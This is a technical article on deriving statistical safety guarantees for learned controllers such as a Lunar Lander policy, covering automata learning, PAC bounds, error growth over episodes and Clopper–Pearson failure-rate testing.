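# Statistical safety guarantees from testing learned controllers when the learned automaton may be inaccurate

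## Learned controllers, learned automata and the question of safety

A learned controller is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that a machine-learning algorithm has produced and that chooses actions from observations. Such rules can control vehicles, robots and industrial plant. People did not write these rules line by line and cannot check them that way, so arguing that they are safe requires another kind of analysis. One approach is to record how the controller behaves and use the records to infer a finite automaton, a model with a limited number of states that verification software can search completely. However, the automaton may be inaccurate, and usually no theorem limits the size of the error.

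A statistical safety guarantee is a more modest claim, such as "with 95 per cent confidence, at most one run in a hundred ends in a crash", and it rests on test runs of the controller itself. Testers can combine the two approaches by using the automaton to choose the tests and then deriving the guarantee statistically from the results. Much of the research on this combination comes from Martin Tappler, Bernhard Aichernig, Edi Muškardin and their colleagues in Graz and Vienna.

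### A spacecraft that must not crash

Lunar Lander is a small simulation used as a benchmark for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A spacecraft starts above the ground with a random push and must land between two flags. Eight numbers describe its state: position, velocity, angle, rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At every time step the controller fires one of three engines or does nothing. When the controller is a neural network, the method is called deep reinforcement learning, and the controller is called an agent or a policy.

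The usual mathematical model of the environment, meaning everything the controller acts on, is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, s_0, A, P\rangle$. Here $S$ is the set of states (infinite, in the lander's case), $s_0$ is a probability distribution over starting states, $A$ is a finite set of actions, and $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. A policy maps each state to an action or to a distribution over actions. An episode is one run from a random starting state to a terminal state, which is good if the craft has landed and bad if it has crashed or run out of time.

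An MDP on its own assigns no probability to a crash, because that depends on who is flying. Once a tester fixes the policy, the choice disappears and every sequence of states has a definite probability. It then makes sense to write

$$p = \Pr(\text{the lander crashes at some step } t \le T)$$

for the failure probability, and to require that $p$ be at most 0.01, say. This is a time-bounded safety requirement. The bound $T$ matters to the tester: after $T$ steps the run either contains a crash or it doesn't. A requirement that the craft should never crash, with no limit on time, would leave every crash-free test undecided.

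Safety in this sense differs from performing the task well. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests separately whether the agent avoids safety violations and how well it performs from a wide variety of states. Some of the landing policies that Tappler and colleagues computed failed the task without causing harm, because they hovered near the landing place and never set down. *SMARLA* (2023), a paper on safety monitors for such agents, points out that an agent that maximises reward may still select unsafe actions along the way. A high average score is therefore weak evidence about $p$.

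### Why a proof is hard to come by

A proof that $p$ is small would have to cover the network, the physics of the spacecraft and the loop between them. Tools such as Reluplex cover only the network, and they prove statements about a single pass through it, for instance that all inputs in a certain range lead to outputs in another range. Even this is NP-complete for common types of network, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the network's size. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, judge that tools of this kind often lack comprehensive safety guarantees and cope poorly with industrial systems that combine several kinds of sensor. The lander also runs its network at every time step, and each output changes the next input, so a proof has to follow the whole set of possible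 states through the episode.

The physics is a separate obstacle. Lunar Lander has source code, but many real systems have no accurate model, and building one is slow. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) add, in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, that legacy software and third-party components rarely come with the up-to-date documentation needed to model them.

The same action in the same state can also have different results, so a controller may land nine times from one position and crash the tenth. Some test methods do not account for this. *Learning from the Test* (2026), for example, presents a method that needs no knowledge of the environment's dynamics but assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic. One run is then enough to settle a test case, but if either is random, each run is only a sample and drawing a conclusion requires statistics.

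### Learning an automaton from recorded runs

Automata learning builds a finite-state model from observed behaviour. Passive learning uses a fixed set of recordings, while active learning starts new runs as it builds the model.

Either form needs a manageable number of distinct observations, which the lander's eight real numbers don't provide. Tappler and colleagues recorded 2,500 Lunar Lander episodes, about 560,000 time steps, and no state occurred twice. An automaton learned directly from these data would have had about 560,000 states and been little more than a copy of the log. Their method, CASTLE, therefore groups similar states into clusters before learning, and it produced automata of about 1,100 states. After the grouping, an episode is a sequence of alternating observations and actions, such as start, main engine, cluster 12, left engine, cluster 40, and so on until a final observation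 that marks a landing or a crash.

Mao and colleagues introduced IOALERGIA, the algorithm that turns such sequences into an MDP. It first combines all the runs into a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ. Each node is labelled with an observation, and each edge with an action and the number of runs that followed it. In a small example from their paper, 22 runs take the same action at the root; 15 lead to an observation B and 7 to an observation C. Dividing each count by the total gives probabilities, but the tree cannot represent runs longer than those recorded.

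To generalise, the algorithm looks for nodes that are really the same state reached by different routes. Two nodes qualify only if they carry the same observation. Then, for every action and every possible next observation, a statistical test based on Hoeffding's inequality compares the frequencies. Suppose a given action occurred $n_1$ times at the first node and led to a given observation in a share $r_1$ of those cases, with $n_2$ and $r_2$ the same figures for the second node. The nodes pass if

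$$|r_1 - r_2| < \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2}}\,\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

The same test has to succeed for every pair of corresponding descendants. Where one node has no data, the comparison passes automatically.

If the nodes pass, the algorithm redirects the second node's incoming edge to the first, combines their subtrees and adds up the counts. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop, which lets a finite model describe runs of any length. A node that matches none of the states found so far becomes a new state. When no nodes remain, the algorithm divides each count by the total for its state and action to get the transition probabilities. In an example from Muškardin's *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), the button on a faulty coffee machine produced coffee in 6 of 7 recorded presses,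 so the learned probability was 6/7, or about 0.86. The true probability was 0.9.

The test merges nodes by default. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the chance that a comparison separates two nodes that truly behave alike, but nothing in the formula limits the chance of merging two nodes that behave differently. For example, the lander might have fired its main engine 100 times at each of two nodes, with no crashes at the next step from the first node and 30 from the second. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the value in the Lunar Lander experiments, the threshold on the right-hand side is about 0.35. The observed difference of 0.30 is smaller, so if no other comparison separates the nodes, they merge into a single state with a crash probability of 15 per cent. With 1,000 visits to each node, the threshold falls to about 0.11, and the same difference would keep them apart.

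Given enough data, the method can work very well. Mao and colleagues tested it on a simulated slot machine whose true model they had written. From 23,246 recorded games, IOALERGIA reduced a tree of 48,373 nodes to 437 states, the same number as in the true model. The convergence theorem behind this result holds in the limit of unlimited data, for systems that fit the algorithm's assumptions, and gives no error bound for a finite sample.

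### Learning by asking

Active learning goes back to Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L∗. L∗ runs chosen input sequences on the system and records the outputs in a table. It treats two input histories as the same state if every continuation tried so far has produced the same outputs after both. It then builds a hypothesis, a complete candidate automaton, from the table and poses an equivalence query to check whether the hypothesis behaves like the system on all inputs. If the answer is no, L∗ receives a counterexample, uses it to add a continuation to the table, and repeats the process.

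Muškardin illustrates this with another coffee machine, which serves coffee only after an even number of coins. The first table contains only single inputs. Whether or not one coin is already in, inserting a coin makes the machine beep and pressing the button alone does nothing. The first hypothesis therefore has a single state and never serves coffee. The counterexample is four coins and then the button. The algorithm extracts the continuation "coin, button" from it, which has different results after no coins and after one coin, and the next hypothesis has the correct three states.

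The equivalence query is the weak point in learning a black-box system. In practice no one can answer it, so the learner tests the hypothesis on many input sequences and accepts it if none reveals a difference. Complete testing is possible only if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, and even then the number of test cases grows exponentially. Stochastic systems are harder still, because a single run doesn't answer a query. *L∗-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) extends L∗ to MDPs by repeating queries to estimate the distribution of outputs. In its experiments, the learned models were more accurate than IOALERGIA's for about the same amount of data. But a safety argument that relies on the model also requires knowing how far it is from the true system, which a comparison between two learners doesn't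 show.

### The automaton as evidence and as guide

Whether that distance matters depends on what the automaton is for.

One use of the automaton is as evidence about the real system. The analyst learns it, passes it to a model checker (a program that computes whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a formal requirement) and assumes that the result holds for the real system. Mao and colleagues used their learned slot machines this way to compute the probabilities of winning various prizes. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* (2020) describes the same approach for neural networks that process sequences, and lists as drawbacks that the automaton is in general only an approximation of the network and may be very large. For the lander, the analyst would ask the model checker for the probability of a crash within $T$ steps in the 1,100-state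 automaton and report the result as $p$. The computation is exact for the automaton. But if the automaton contains a state like the merged one above, with a 15 per cent chance of a crash where the true chance is sometimes 0 and sometimes 30 per cent, the reported probability can be too high or too low, and the output does not show the error.

The other use of the automaton is to guide testing of the real system. Muškardin uses it to compute how to steer the lander into a region of interest. Each test run steers the craft this way in the actual simulator, and once the craft reaches the region, the controller under test flies the rest of the episode. The run passes if the craft lands and fails if it crashes or runs out of time. If the craft never reaches the region, the run is inconclusive. An inaccurate automaton can waste runs or direct tests to the wrong places, but it can't make a crash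 count as a landing, because the outcome is observed in the simulator.

Safety can also be assessed without a learned automaton, by sampling runs and applying a statistical test to them, which is called statistical model checking. Mao and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring a learned model. The first, that random runs of an MDP are not well defined until something chooses the actions, does not apply here because the controller chooses them. The second is that a learned model can be used to answer new questions without new runs. This is a real advantage, but its value depends on the model's accuracy.

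When a learned automaton guides the testing, the open question is how small a failure probability the tester can claim from the results, and for which starting conditions, if the automaton may be wrong. A single crash refutes the claim that the controller never crashes, however inaccurate the automaton is. A long series of tests with few or no crashes is harder to interpret, particularly because the automaton influenced where those tests started.

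## What can be known about the accuracy of a learned automaton

Calling a learned automaton "accurate" can mean that it behaves exactly like the real system, that its learning algorithm would reach the right model given unlimited data, or that it agrees with the system on most runs from a stated distribution. After a finite number of runs, a tester can quantify only the agreement on most runs, and usually too coarsely to help with rare failures.

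### Exact equivalence

Two deterministic systems are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The outputs of an MDP are random, so Tappler and colleagues call two MDPs equivalent if, after any history of inputs and outputs and for any next input, both assign the same probabilities to the next output. They prove that a version of L∗ always learns a model equivalent to the true system, provided that a perfect teacher supplies the exact probabilities and finds a counterexample whenever one exists. Each hypothesis is the smallest MDP that fits the answers so far, so each counterexample forces the learner to add at least one state. Since the true system has finitely many states, the teacher eventually finds no more counterexamples, and the final hypothesis is correct.

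Testers have no such teacher. The same proof shows that if neither model has more than $n$ states, any difference between them appears in some sequence of at most $n^2+1$ inputs, so tests might have to be that long. For a 1,100-state lander automaton, the bound is about 1.2 million inputs, while the average recorded episode had about 220. To prove the automaton exactly right, the tester would also need the exact output probabilities after every such sequence. Finite testing can't provide these, although it can show that an automaton is wrong.

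### Convergence in the limit

IOALERGIA and the sampling-based L∗ for MDPs both have convergence theorems, which hold in the limit of unlimited data. In the proof for L∗, the learner has $n$ recorded runs and uses Hoeffding tests, like those in IOALERGIA, to decide which histories lead to the same state. The error parameter of the tests shrinks as the data grow, with $\alpha_n = 1/n^r$ for some $r > 2$. If there are $k$ possible outputs, the chance that any test gives a wrong answer is at most $4kn\alpha_n$ for large enough $n$. The sum of these chances over all $n$ is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, wrong answers occur at only finitely many values of $n$. After the last of these, the automaton has the right structure, and its transition probabilities approach the true ones by the law of large numbers. *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model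 Checking Perspective* (Mao et al., 2016) proves that the probabilities a model checker computes for temporal-logic properties also converge.

The theorem gives no error bound for a finite sample because nobody can tell whether the last error has already happened. The number of runs needed depends on facts about the unknown system, such as how rarely random inputs reach some part of it and how similar its states are. The proof requires twice the test's threshold to be less than the smallest difference between two distinct probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.05$, distinguishing a crash probability of 0.010 from one of 0.011 therefore requires about 30 million visits to each of the two nodes.

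The algorithm covered by the theorem also differs from the one people run. The proof assumes uniformly random test inputs and no stopping rule. In their experiments, Tappler and colleagues kept $\alpha$ fixed at 0.05, because this worked better, and stopped once nearly all histories matched exactly one state. Muškardin later changed the stopping rule to stop when the share of unambiguous histories levels off, and claims convergence only with stopping disabled.

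A learned model can be very inaccurate even after a lot of data. Tappler and colleagues measured this on systems whose true models they knew. In one, a robot crosses a grid of different terrains and sometimes slips onto a neighbouring tile. The true model has 35 states, which IOALERGIA merged into 21 after almost 390,000 runs. In the merged model, the maximum probability of reaching the goal within 11 steps was 0.23, but the true value was 0.96. L∗ recovered all 35 states from about the same amount of data and gave 0.97.

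L∗ did worse on a protocol in which two processes toss coins until they agree. The maximum probability that they finish in disagreement, the first with heads and the second with tails, is 0.107, but in the models learned by both algorithms it is 0. Many of the protocol's states are so hard to reach that no run visited them during learning, so the L∗ model had 163 states and the IOALERGIA model had 94, while the true model has 272. This is about the worst error possible for a safety analysis, because model checking cannot find a failure that is missing from the model.

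A learned automaton can have the right number of states and still be inaccurate. On a simulated slot machine, L∗ found all 109 states from 1.6 million runs, but the maximum probability of winning a particular prize was 0.670 in the learned automaton, compared with a true value of 0.644. Tappler and colleagues presume that some transitions led to the wrong states. The results were much better with 7.5 million runs.

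### Agreement on most runs

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives up exactness in return for a guarantee from finite data. The tester fixes a distribution $D$ over test sequences before learning starts. A hypothesis is acceptable if a sequence drawn from $D$ reveals a difference from the real system with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the whole procedure may end with an unacceptable hypothesis with probability at most $\delta$. (This $\varepsilon$ is an error tolerance and has nothing to do with IOALERGIA's parameter of the same name.)

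The equivalence query then becomes a sampling exercise. The tester draws $m$ independent sequences from $D$, runs them on both the system and the hypothesis, and accepts the hypothesis if all results agree. For the $i$-th such check, Muškardin gives the sample size

$$m_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right).$$

If the true rate of disagreement is above $\varepsilon$, the chance that $m$ independent sequences all agree is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Substituting the formula for $m_i$ gives a bound of $\delta/2^i$. Over all possible checks, these bounds add up to $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \dots$, which is at most $\delta$. The formula includes the term $i \ln 2$ because every additional check is another opportunity for an inaccurate hypothesis to pass by luck, so each check has to be slightly stricter than the one before.

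With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first check needs $100 \times (2.996 + 0.693)$, or 369 sequences, and the tenth needs 993. A simulator can easily run that many, and the guarantee holds regardless of the network's internal structure.

An automaton that agrees with the system on 99 per cent of runs may still be wrong about every crash. Suppose the system is deterministic once the test sequence is fixed, and a model checker proves that the automaton never crashes. Every real crash is then a disagreement, so the crash probability under $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$. But if the system crashes in 0.9 per cent of runs, the automaton can still agree with it on the other 99.1 per cent. If the system crashes once in 1,000 runs, there is a 69 per cent chance that the 369 sequences contain no crash for the learner to learn from.

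The tester can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, the first check needs 36,889 sequences, which may still be feasible. However, those sequences are runs of the real system, drawn from $D$, so the tester can bound the failure rate under $D$ by counting the crashes directly, without the automaton.

In a random environment, a single run can't show whether an automaton is right to predict a 15 per cent chance of a crash. A PAC claim about an MDP would therefore have to bound the distance between two probability distributions.

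### A verifier whose model carries a guarantee

PAC learning does support a claim about safety in some settings. Chen, Lii and colleagues (2015), in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis*, apply it to ordinary computer programs that contain assertions, which are conditions that should hold whenever a run reaches them. A program takes one of two branches at each branching point, so a run can be recorded as a string of zeros and ones, called its decision vector. A vector is feasible if some input produces it. The set of feasible vectors is generally too complicated to compute, so they learn a finite automaton that approximates it. They also construct a second automaton from the source code that accepts every vector that passes through a failed assertion, feasible or not.

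The learner checks whether a particular vector is feasible by passing it to a conventional software verifier. Once it has a candidate automaton, the procedure looks for a vector that both the candidate and the error automaton accept. If the vector is feasible, it is a real bug; otherwise, it is a counterexample used to improve the candidate, and the search repeats. When no vector is accepted by both automata, the procedure samples feasible vectors and checks that the candidate accepts them all. If it does, then with the chosen confidence, the candidate rejects less than a share $\varepsilon$ of what the sampler produces. The candidate rejects every feasible vector with a failed assertion, so the probability of sampling an error is also less than $\varepsilon$, with the same confidence.

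The guarantee depends on how inputs are sampled. Uniformly random inputs almost never reach some branches. For example, a branch that requires two 64-bit integers to both be zero is reached with probability $2^{-128}$. Chen and colleagues therefore use a concolic tester, a tool that runs the program and then solves for new inputs that reverse one of the decisions it took. Successive inputs from such a tool depend on each other, which would break the PAC argument. Treating a batch of inputs as one sample and restarting the tool after each batch avoids this problem, because the batches are then independent and have the same distribution. The resulting guarantee is that, with the chosen confidence, one more batch from the same tool with the same settings would reveal an error with probability below $\varepsilon$. It does not bound how often the program fails for its users.

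The experiments in *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* used 24 small recursive programs from a 2015 verification competition, 8 of them faulty. With the best of five learning algorithms, the prototype verified 15 programs, found the error in 6, ran out of time on 1 and passed 2 faulty programs as correct. The theorem allows such misses, because at these settings it guarantees only that the automaton will cover more than 90 per cent of batches. Measured coverage on 1,500 fresh batches was 99.1 per cent. The automaton also helped find errors, since comparing it with the error automaton revealed four of the six, while the sampled runs revealed only two.

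Chen and colleagues believe the approach would extend to black-box systems without much difficulty. This seems optimistic for a learned controller, because the procedure relies on the source code both to build the error automaton and to decide whether a vector is feasible.

### Networks that passed the random tests

Muškardin's experiments with recurrent neural networks show how much the choice of $D$ matters. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps an internal memory between steps. The networks in these experiments always give the same yes-or-no answer to a given sequence, so the PAC argument applies to them directly. Muškardin trained them on simple formal languages, including the seven Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training and validation data.

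L∗ then extracted an automaton from each network, using different methods to search for counterexamples. The PAC check drew random words from a fixed distribution. The model-guided check used the current hypothesis to return to known states and explored new continuations from them. Each extraction could run for up to 500 seconds.

| Tomita grammar | Counterexamples, PAC | States, PAC | Counterexamples, model-guided | States, model-guided |
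|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 11 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 44 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 85 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 115 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 6 | 318 | 121 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 33 |

L∗ adds a state only when the network's answers require it, so Muškardin treats the larger automaton as the more faithful one. For the third grammar, the five-state automaton that passed the PAC check accepts exactly the Tomita 3 language. An analyst who verified it would have verified the language the network was supposed to learn and missed the network's mistakes. Random sampling could find these mistakes, but slowly. In another pair of runs on the same grammar, random sampling needed 33,929 words to find the first counterexample to the five-state model, while model-guided sampling needed 1,428.

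A further experiment tested a model that had been PAC-learned, with strict settings of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, from a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. Learning stopped after two counterexamples. The formula required the last hypothesis to pass about 6,700 random words. Muškardin then applied model-guided testing to this hypothesis. A general-purpose method found six counterexamples, each after between 15 and 354 tests, with an average of 166. A second method, designed to favour inputs that change the automaton's state (here, the parentheses), also found six, each within 14 tests.

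These results are consistent with the PAC theorem. If the automaton and the network disagree on fewer than one random word in 1,000, finding a disagreement by random sampling takes at least 1,000 words on average. The guided tests came from a different distribution, which the theorem does not cover. The symbols in the random words were chosen uniformly, so most symbols were letters, and deeply nested parentheses were rare. Muškardin warns of a "false sense of security" when the sampling distribution differs from actual use, and prefers model-guided testing when the distribution in actual use is unknown. Similarly, in a 2023 competition on extracting models from neural networks, one 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on the organisers' unseen test data, but a stronger search still found many counterexamples.

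The comparison uses the number of states, which measures closeness to exact equivalence, whereas the PAC guarantee concerns the error rate under $D$. A 3,945-state automaton need not have a much lower error rate than a five-state one. Muškardin reports one representative run per network, not averages. The guided search also gives up the PAC guarantee, because its test distribution changes with every new hypothesis. It is good at finding faults, and black-box checking, which alternates learning with model checking and testing, makes use of this. But a guided search that finds no faults does not bound the error rate.

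### Where a controller's automaton goes wrong

Automata learned from controllers in physical environments have further sources of error. The most obvious is finite data, because IOALERGIA merges nodes unless a test finds a difference between them. With the Lunar Lander setting, if the lander took an action at most 11 times at each of two nodes, the test cannot distinguish the nodes by that action's results, even if the action always led to a crash at one node and never did at the other. A good controller rarely enters dangerous states, so these are likely to have the fewest visits and therefore to be merged with safer ones.

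Clustering continuous states causes a different kind of error, which more data may not fix. CASTLE can first reduce the number of state variables, and Tappler and colleagues recommend keeping the combinations that best predict the agent's action. This makes sense for control, but two states in which the agent fires the same engine may have very different risks of a crash, and a reduction chosen to predict actions is not designed to keep them apart.

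Clustering can also destroy the Markov property, the assumption that the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose that cluster 12 contains both slow and fast descents at about the same height. A craft descending slowly never crashes at the next step, and one descending fast crashes 30 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of the craft that enter from cluster 40 are fast, but only 20 per cent of those that enter from cluster 7, then the chance of a crash from cluster 12 is 24 per cent after cluster 40 and 6 per cent after cluster 7. The sequence of clusters is therefore not Markov, although the physics still is, since the full state includes the speed.

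IOALERGIA can partly repair this by keeping two automaton states for cluster 12, one for each route. In this example it would need roughly 370 visits by each route to detect the difference. But speed varies continuously, and earlier clusters may give more information about it, so perhaps no finite number of states can capture the process completely. The convergence theorems assume that the observed system is a finite MDP in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. A clustered lander may not satisfy this assumption, in which case the learned automaton may remain inaccurate even with unlimited data.

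The learned probabilities also depend on which controller was recorded. A cluster's crash probability is an average over the positions inside it, weighted by how often the recorded controller visited them. A controller that enters cluster 12 faster than the recorded one has a higher crash risk than the automaton shows, even with the same spacecraft.

Tappler and colleagues write that the first model is unlikely to capture the environment accurately because of the abstraction. CASTLE improves the model by computing a policy from it, flying that policy in the simulator, and learning again from the new runs, until the policies consistently land the craft. This stopping criterion suits their purpose, which was to compute good policies. But computing a good policy only requires the model to rank the available actions correctly, and a model that does so can still give a crash probability that is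 wrong by a factor of ten.

### How small errors grow over an episode

An automaton that is nearly right at every step can still be badly wrong about a whole episode. The size of the possible error follows from a standard coupling argument, in which two random processes run side by side.

Fix the controller, so that the real system and the automaton are both processes that move from state to state without further choices. Assume that they share the same finite set of states and the same starting distribution. Let $P(s,\cdot)$ be the real distribution of the next state after $s$, and $\hat P(s,\cdot)$ the automaton's. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the largest error in a single step, measured by the total variation distance:

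$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\left|P(s,s')-\hat P(s,s')\right| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

Start both processes in the same state. Whenever two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it is possible to draw one outcome from each in such a way that the outcomes coincide with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As long as the processes are in the same state, they therefore move together at the next step with at least this probability. They stay together for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and while they are together, either both crash or neither does. With $p$ for the real probability of a crash within $H$ steps and $\hat p$ for the automaton's, this gives

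$$|p-\hat p| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon.$$

For a one-step error of 0.001 and an episode of 200 steps, the bound is about 0.18. If a model checker computes a crash probability of 1 per cent from such an automaton, the true probability could be between 0 and 19 per cent.

The error can actually grow with the length of a run, as the bound allows. If a system crashes with probability 0.001 at every step, and the automaton is correct except that it omits the crash, the automaton gives a crash probability of 0 when the true probability over 200 steps is 18 per cent. The error bound in a PAC guarantee for a deterministic system doesn't grow with run length, because its $\varepsilon$ already applies to whole runs.

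The derivation needs the one-step bound to hold in every state that a run can reach. A small average error isn't enough, because the model may be least accurate in the states where the controller is in most danger. The derivation also assumes that the states show whether a crash has occurred. If clustering has destroyed the Markov property, the argument still holds only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the error after every possible history, which is a much stronger requirement. In the cluster 12 example, an automaton with a single state for that cluster has a one-step error of at least 0.09 after one of the two routes, whatever probability it assigns.

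Actual errors can be far smaller than the bound, because errors in different states may cancel or may not affect the crash probability. Muškardin compared learned models with known true ones over increasing horizons, up to 20 steps for a Bluetooth device with artificial faults and up to 50 steps for a 72-state grid, and the learned models stayed accurate throughout. This is encouraging for finite systems of this size, but the comparison required the true model, which a tester who needs a learned model does not have.

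Without the true model, the tester has to derive $\varepsilon$ from the data. If the 560,000 recorded time steps of Lunar Lander are spread evenly over 1,100 states, each state has about 500 visits. Hoeffding's inequality then places a single transition probability within about 0.06 of its estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, and over 200 steps an error of that size makes the bound practically 1. Reducing the error over a whole episode to 0.01 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00005. Even in the most favourable case, where a transition to a crash never occurs in the data, the tester needs some 60,000 visits to the state to rule out a probability above that value. Interval models, which replace each estimated probability with a range, and conformal prediction, which calibrates a model's errors on fresh runs, are meant to give usable bounds from realistic amounts of data.

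## Failure probabilities measured on the controller itself

A tester can estimate the failure probability by running the controller in its environment, or in a trusted simulator, and counting failures, so errors in the automaton don't affect the estimate. With the controller fixed, each episode either fails or succeeds, like the toss of a coin with unknown bias $p$. The statistics of coin tossing therefore apply regardless of the size of the network or the complexity of the physics.

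The comparison holds only if every episode has the same failure probability and no outcome influences another. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a procedure for checking controllers that a vendor supplies as sealed software. To meet these conditions, they reset the simulator before each episode and draw the starting state and all the noise afresh from a fixed test distribution. A tester who reused one random seed 3,000 times would learn no more than from a single episode. If the conditions hold, the number of failures $K$ in $n$ episodes has a binomial distribution:

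$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

### When no episode fails

Suppose that $n$ episodes end without a crash. By the same reasoning as in the PAC check, with crashes in place of disagreements, the tester can rule out every failure probability of $p_0$ or more, with a tolerated chance of error $\delta$, if $(1-p_0)^n \le \delta$, or

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives 2,995 episodes. If the controller passes them all, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000. For $p_0 = 0.01$, 299 episodes are enough.

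At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about $3/p_0$ episodes, so halving the limit from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the number needed, from 2,995 to 5,990. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent at a limit of 0.001 increases it less, to 4,603.

The weakness of the zero-failure test is that a single crash, even in episode 2,000, rules out the planned claim. The tester then needs a bound that works for any number of failures.

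### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The Clopper–Pearson method provides one. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the upper bound $p_U$ is the failure probability at which a result this good or better would have had a chance of only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

For three crashes in 1,000 episodes, $p_U$ is about 0.0077 at 95 per cent confidence. With no crashes, the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula. One crash raises the number of episodes needed to claim $p<0.001$ from 2,995 to 4,742. A tester who also wants a lower bound splits $\delta$ between the two bounds, and the three crashes then give an interval from about 0.0006 to 0.0087.

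Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true value with at least the stated confidence for every $n$ and every $p$. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, does not guarantee this. After ten episodes without a crash, its estimate and standard error are both 0, so it would imply that the controller never crashes. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods of software that estimates probabilities by simulation. For a fixed number of runs, only five of eight tools used a method that always achieves its stated confidence.

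Hoeffding's inequality gives another valid bound. To estimate $p$ to within $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, which is 18,445 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701 for the same precision, and that worst case occurs when half the episodes fail. For a good controller the gap is far wider, because Hoeffding's margin takes no account of how small $p$ is. From three crashes in 1,000 episodes, its one-sided bound is 0.042, over five times the Clopper–Pearson figure. To show $p<0.001$ from failure-free episodes, a tester relying on Hoeffding would need about 1.5 million of them.

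For pass-or-fail outcomes, the zero-failure formula is useful for planning a short test that the tester expects the controller to pass, and Clopper–Pearson is better once some failures are likely. Hoeffding's inequality is easy to compute by hand and also applies to quantities that vary over a known range, such as the total reward of an episode. Even for these quantities, its bound can be almost useless when the range is wide. In one of the CORE-RL experiments, a controller earned an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 episodes, but the Hoeffding lower bound on its true average was −273.54 because the possible rewards spanned a range of about 20,000.

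The pass-or-fail results of the same experiments are more informative. GS and colleagues tested twelve controllers, trained with four algorithms on each of three simulated robots. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a safety budget. To pass, a controller had to have a failure probability of at most 5 per cent, established with 90 per cent confidence. Without added noise, two of the twelve passed. One controller for a four-legged robot completed its task in 98.5 per cent of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent.

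The narrowest miss was a controller for a simulated car. It failed in 4.60 per cent of 10,000 episodes, which is under the limit, but its upper bound was 5.10 per cent. That bound includes a correction. GS and colleagues wanted their claims to hold for nine noise settings at once, so they gave each setting a ninth of the permitted 10 per cent chance of error. Without the correction, each of the nine bounds would have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and at least one could easily be wrong. If they had tested only the noise-free setting, the bound would have been about 4.9 per cent and the controller would have passed.

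### Why "unsafe" should be the null hypothesis

A tester who has to decide whether to approve a controller can put the same calculation as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the statement that stands unless the data contradict it, and the alternative is the statement that the tester hopes to establish. Here they are

$$H_0: p \ge p_0 \quad\text{(unsafe)}, \qquad H_1: p < p_0 \quad\text{(safe enough)}.$$

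The tester rejects $H_0$ if at most $c$ of $n$ episodes fail. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means approving an unsafe controller. The test keeps the probability of this error at or below $\delta$. A type II error is withholding approval from a controller that is safe enough. The power of the test is the probability of approving such a controller, which depends on how far its true failure probability is below the limit.

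The following designs all test a limit of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, and differ in the number of failures they allow.

| Failures allowed | Episodes | Chance of approval if $p=0.001$ | Chance of approval if $p=0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |
| 10 | 1,693 | over 99.9% | 77% |

The zero-failure test needs the fewest episodes, but it rejects more than three quarters of controllers whose failure probability is half the allowed limit. Running more episodes and allowing a few failures makes the test more likely to approve such controllers without increasing the risk of approving an unsafe one.

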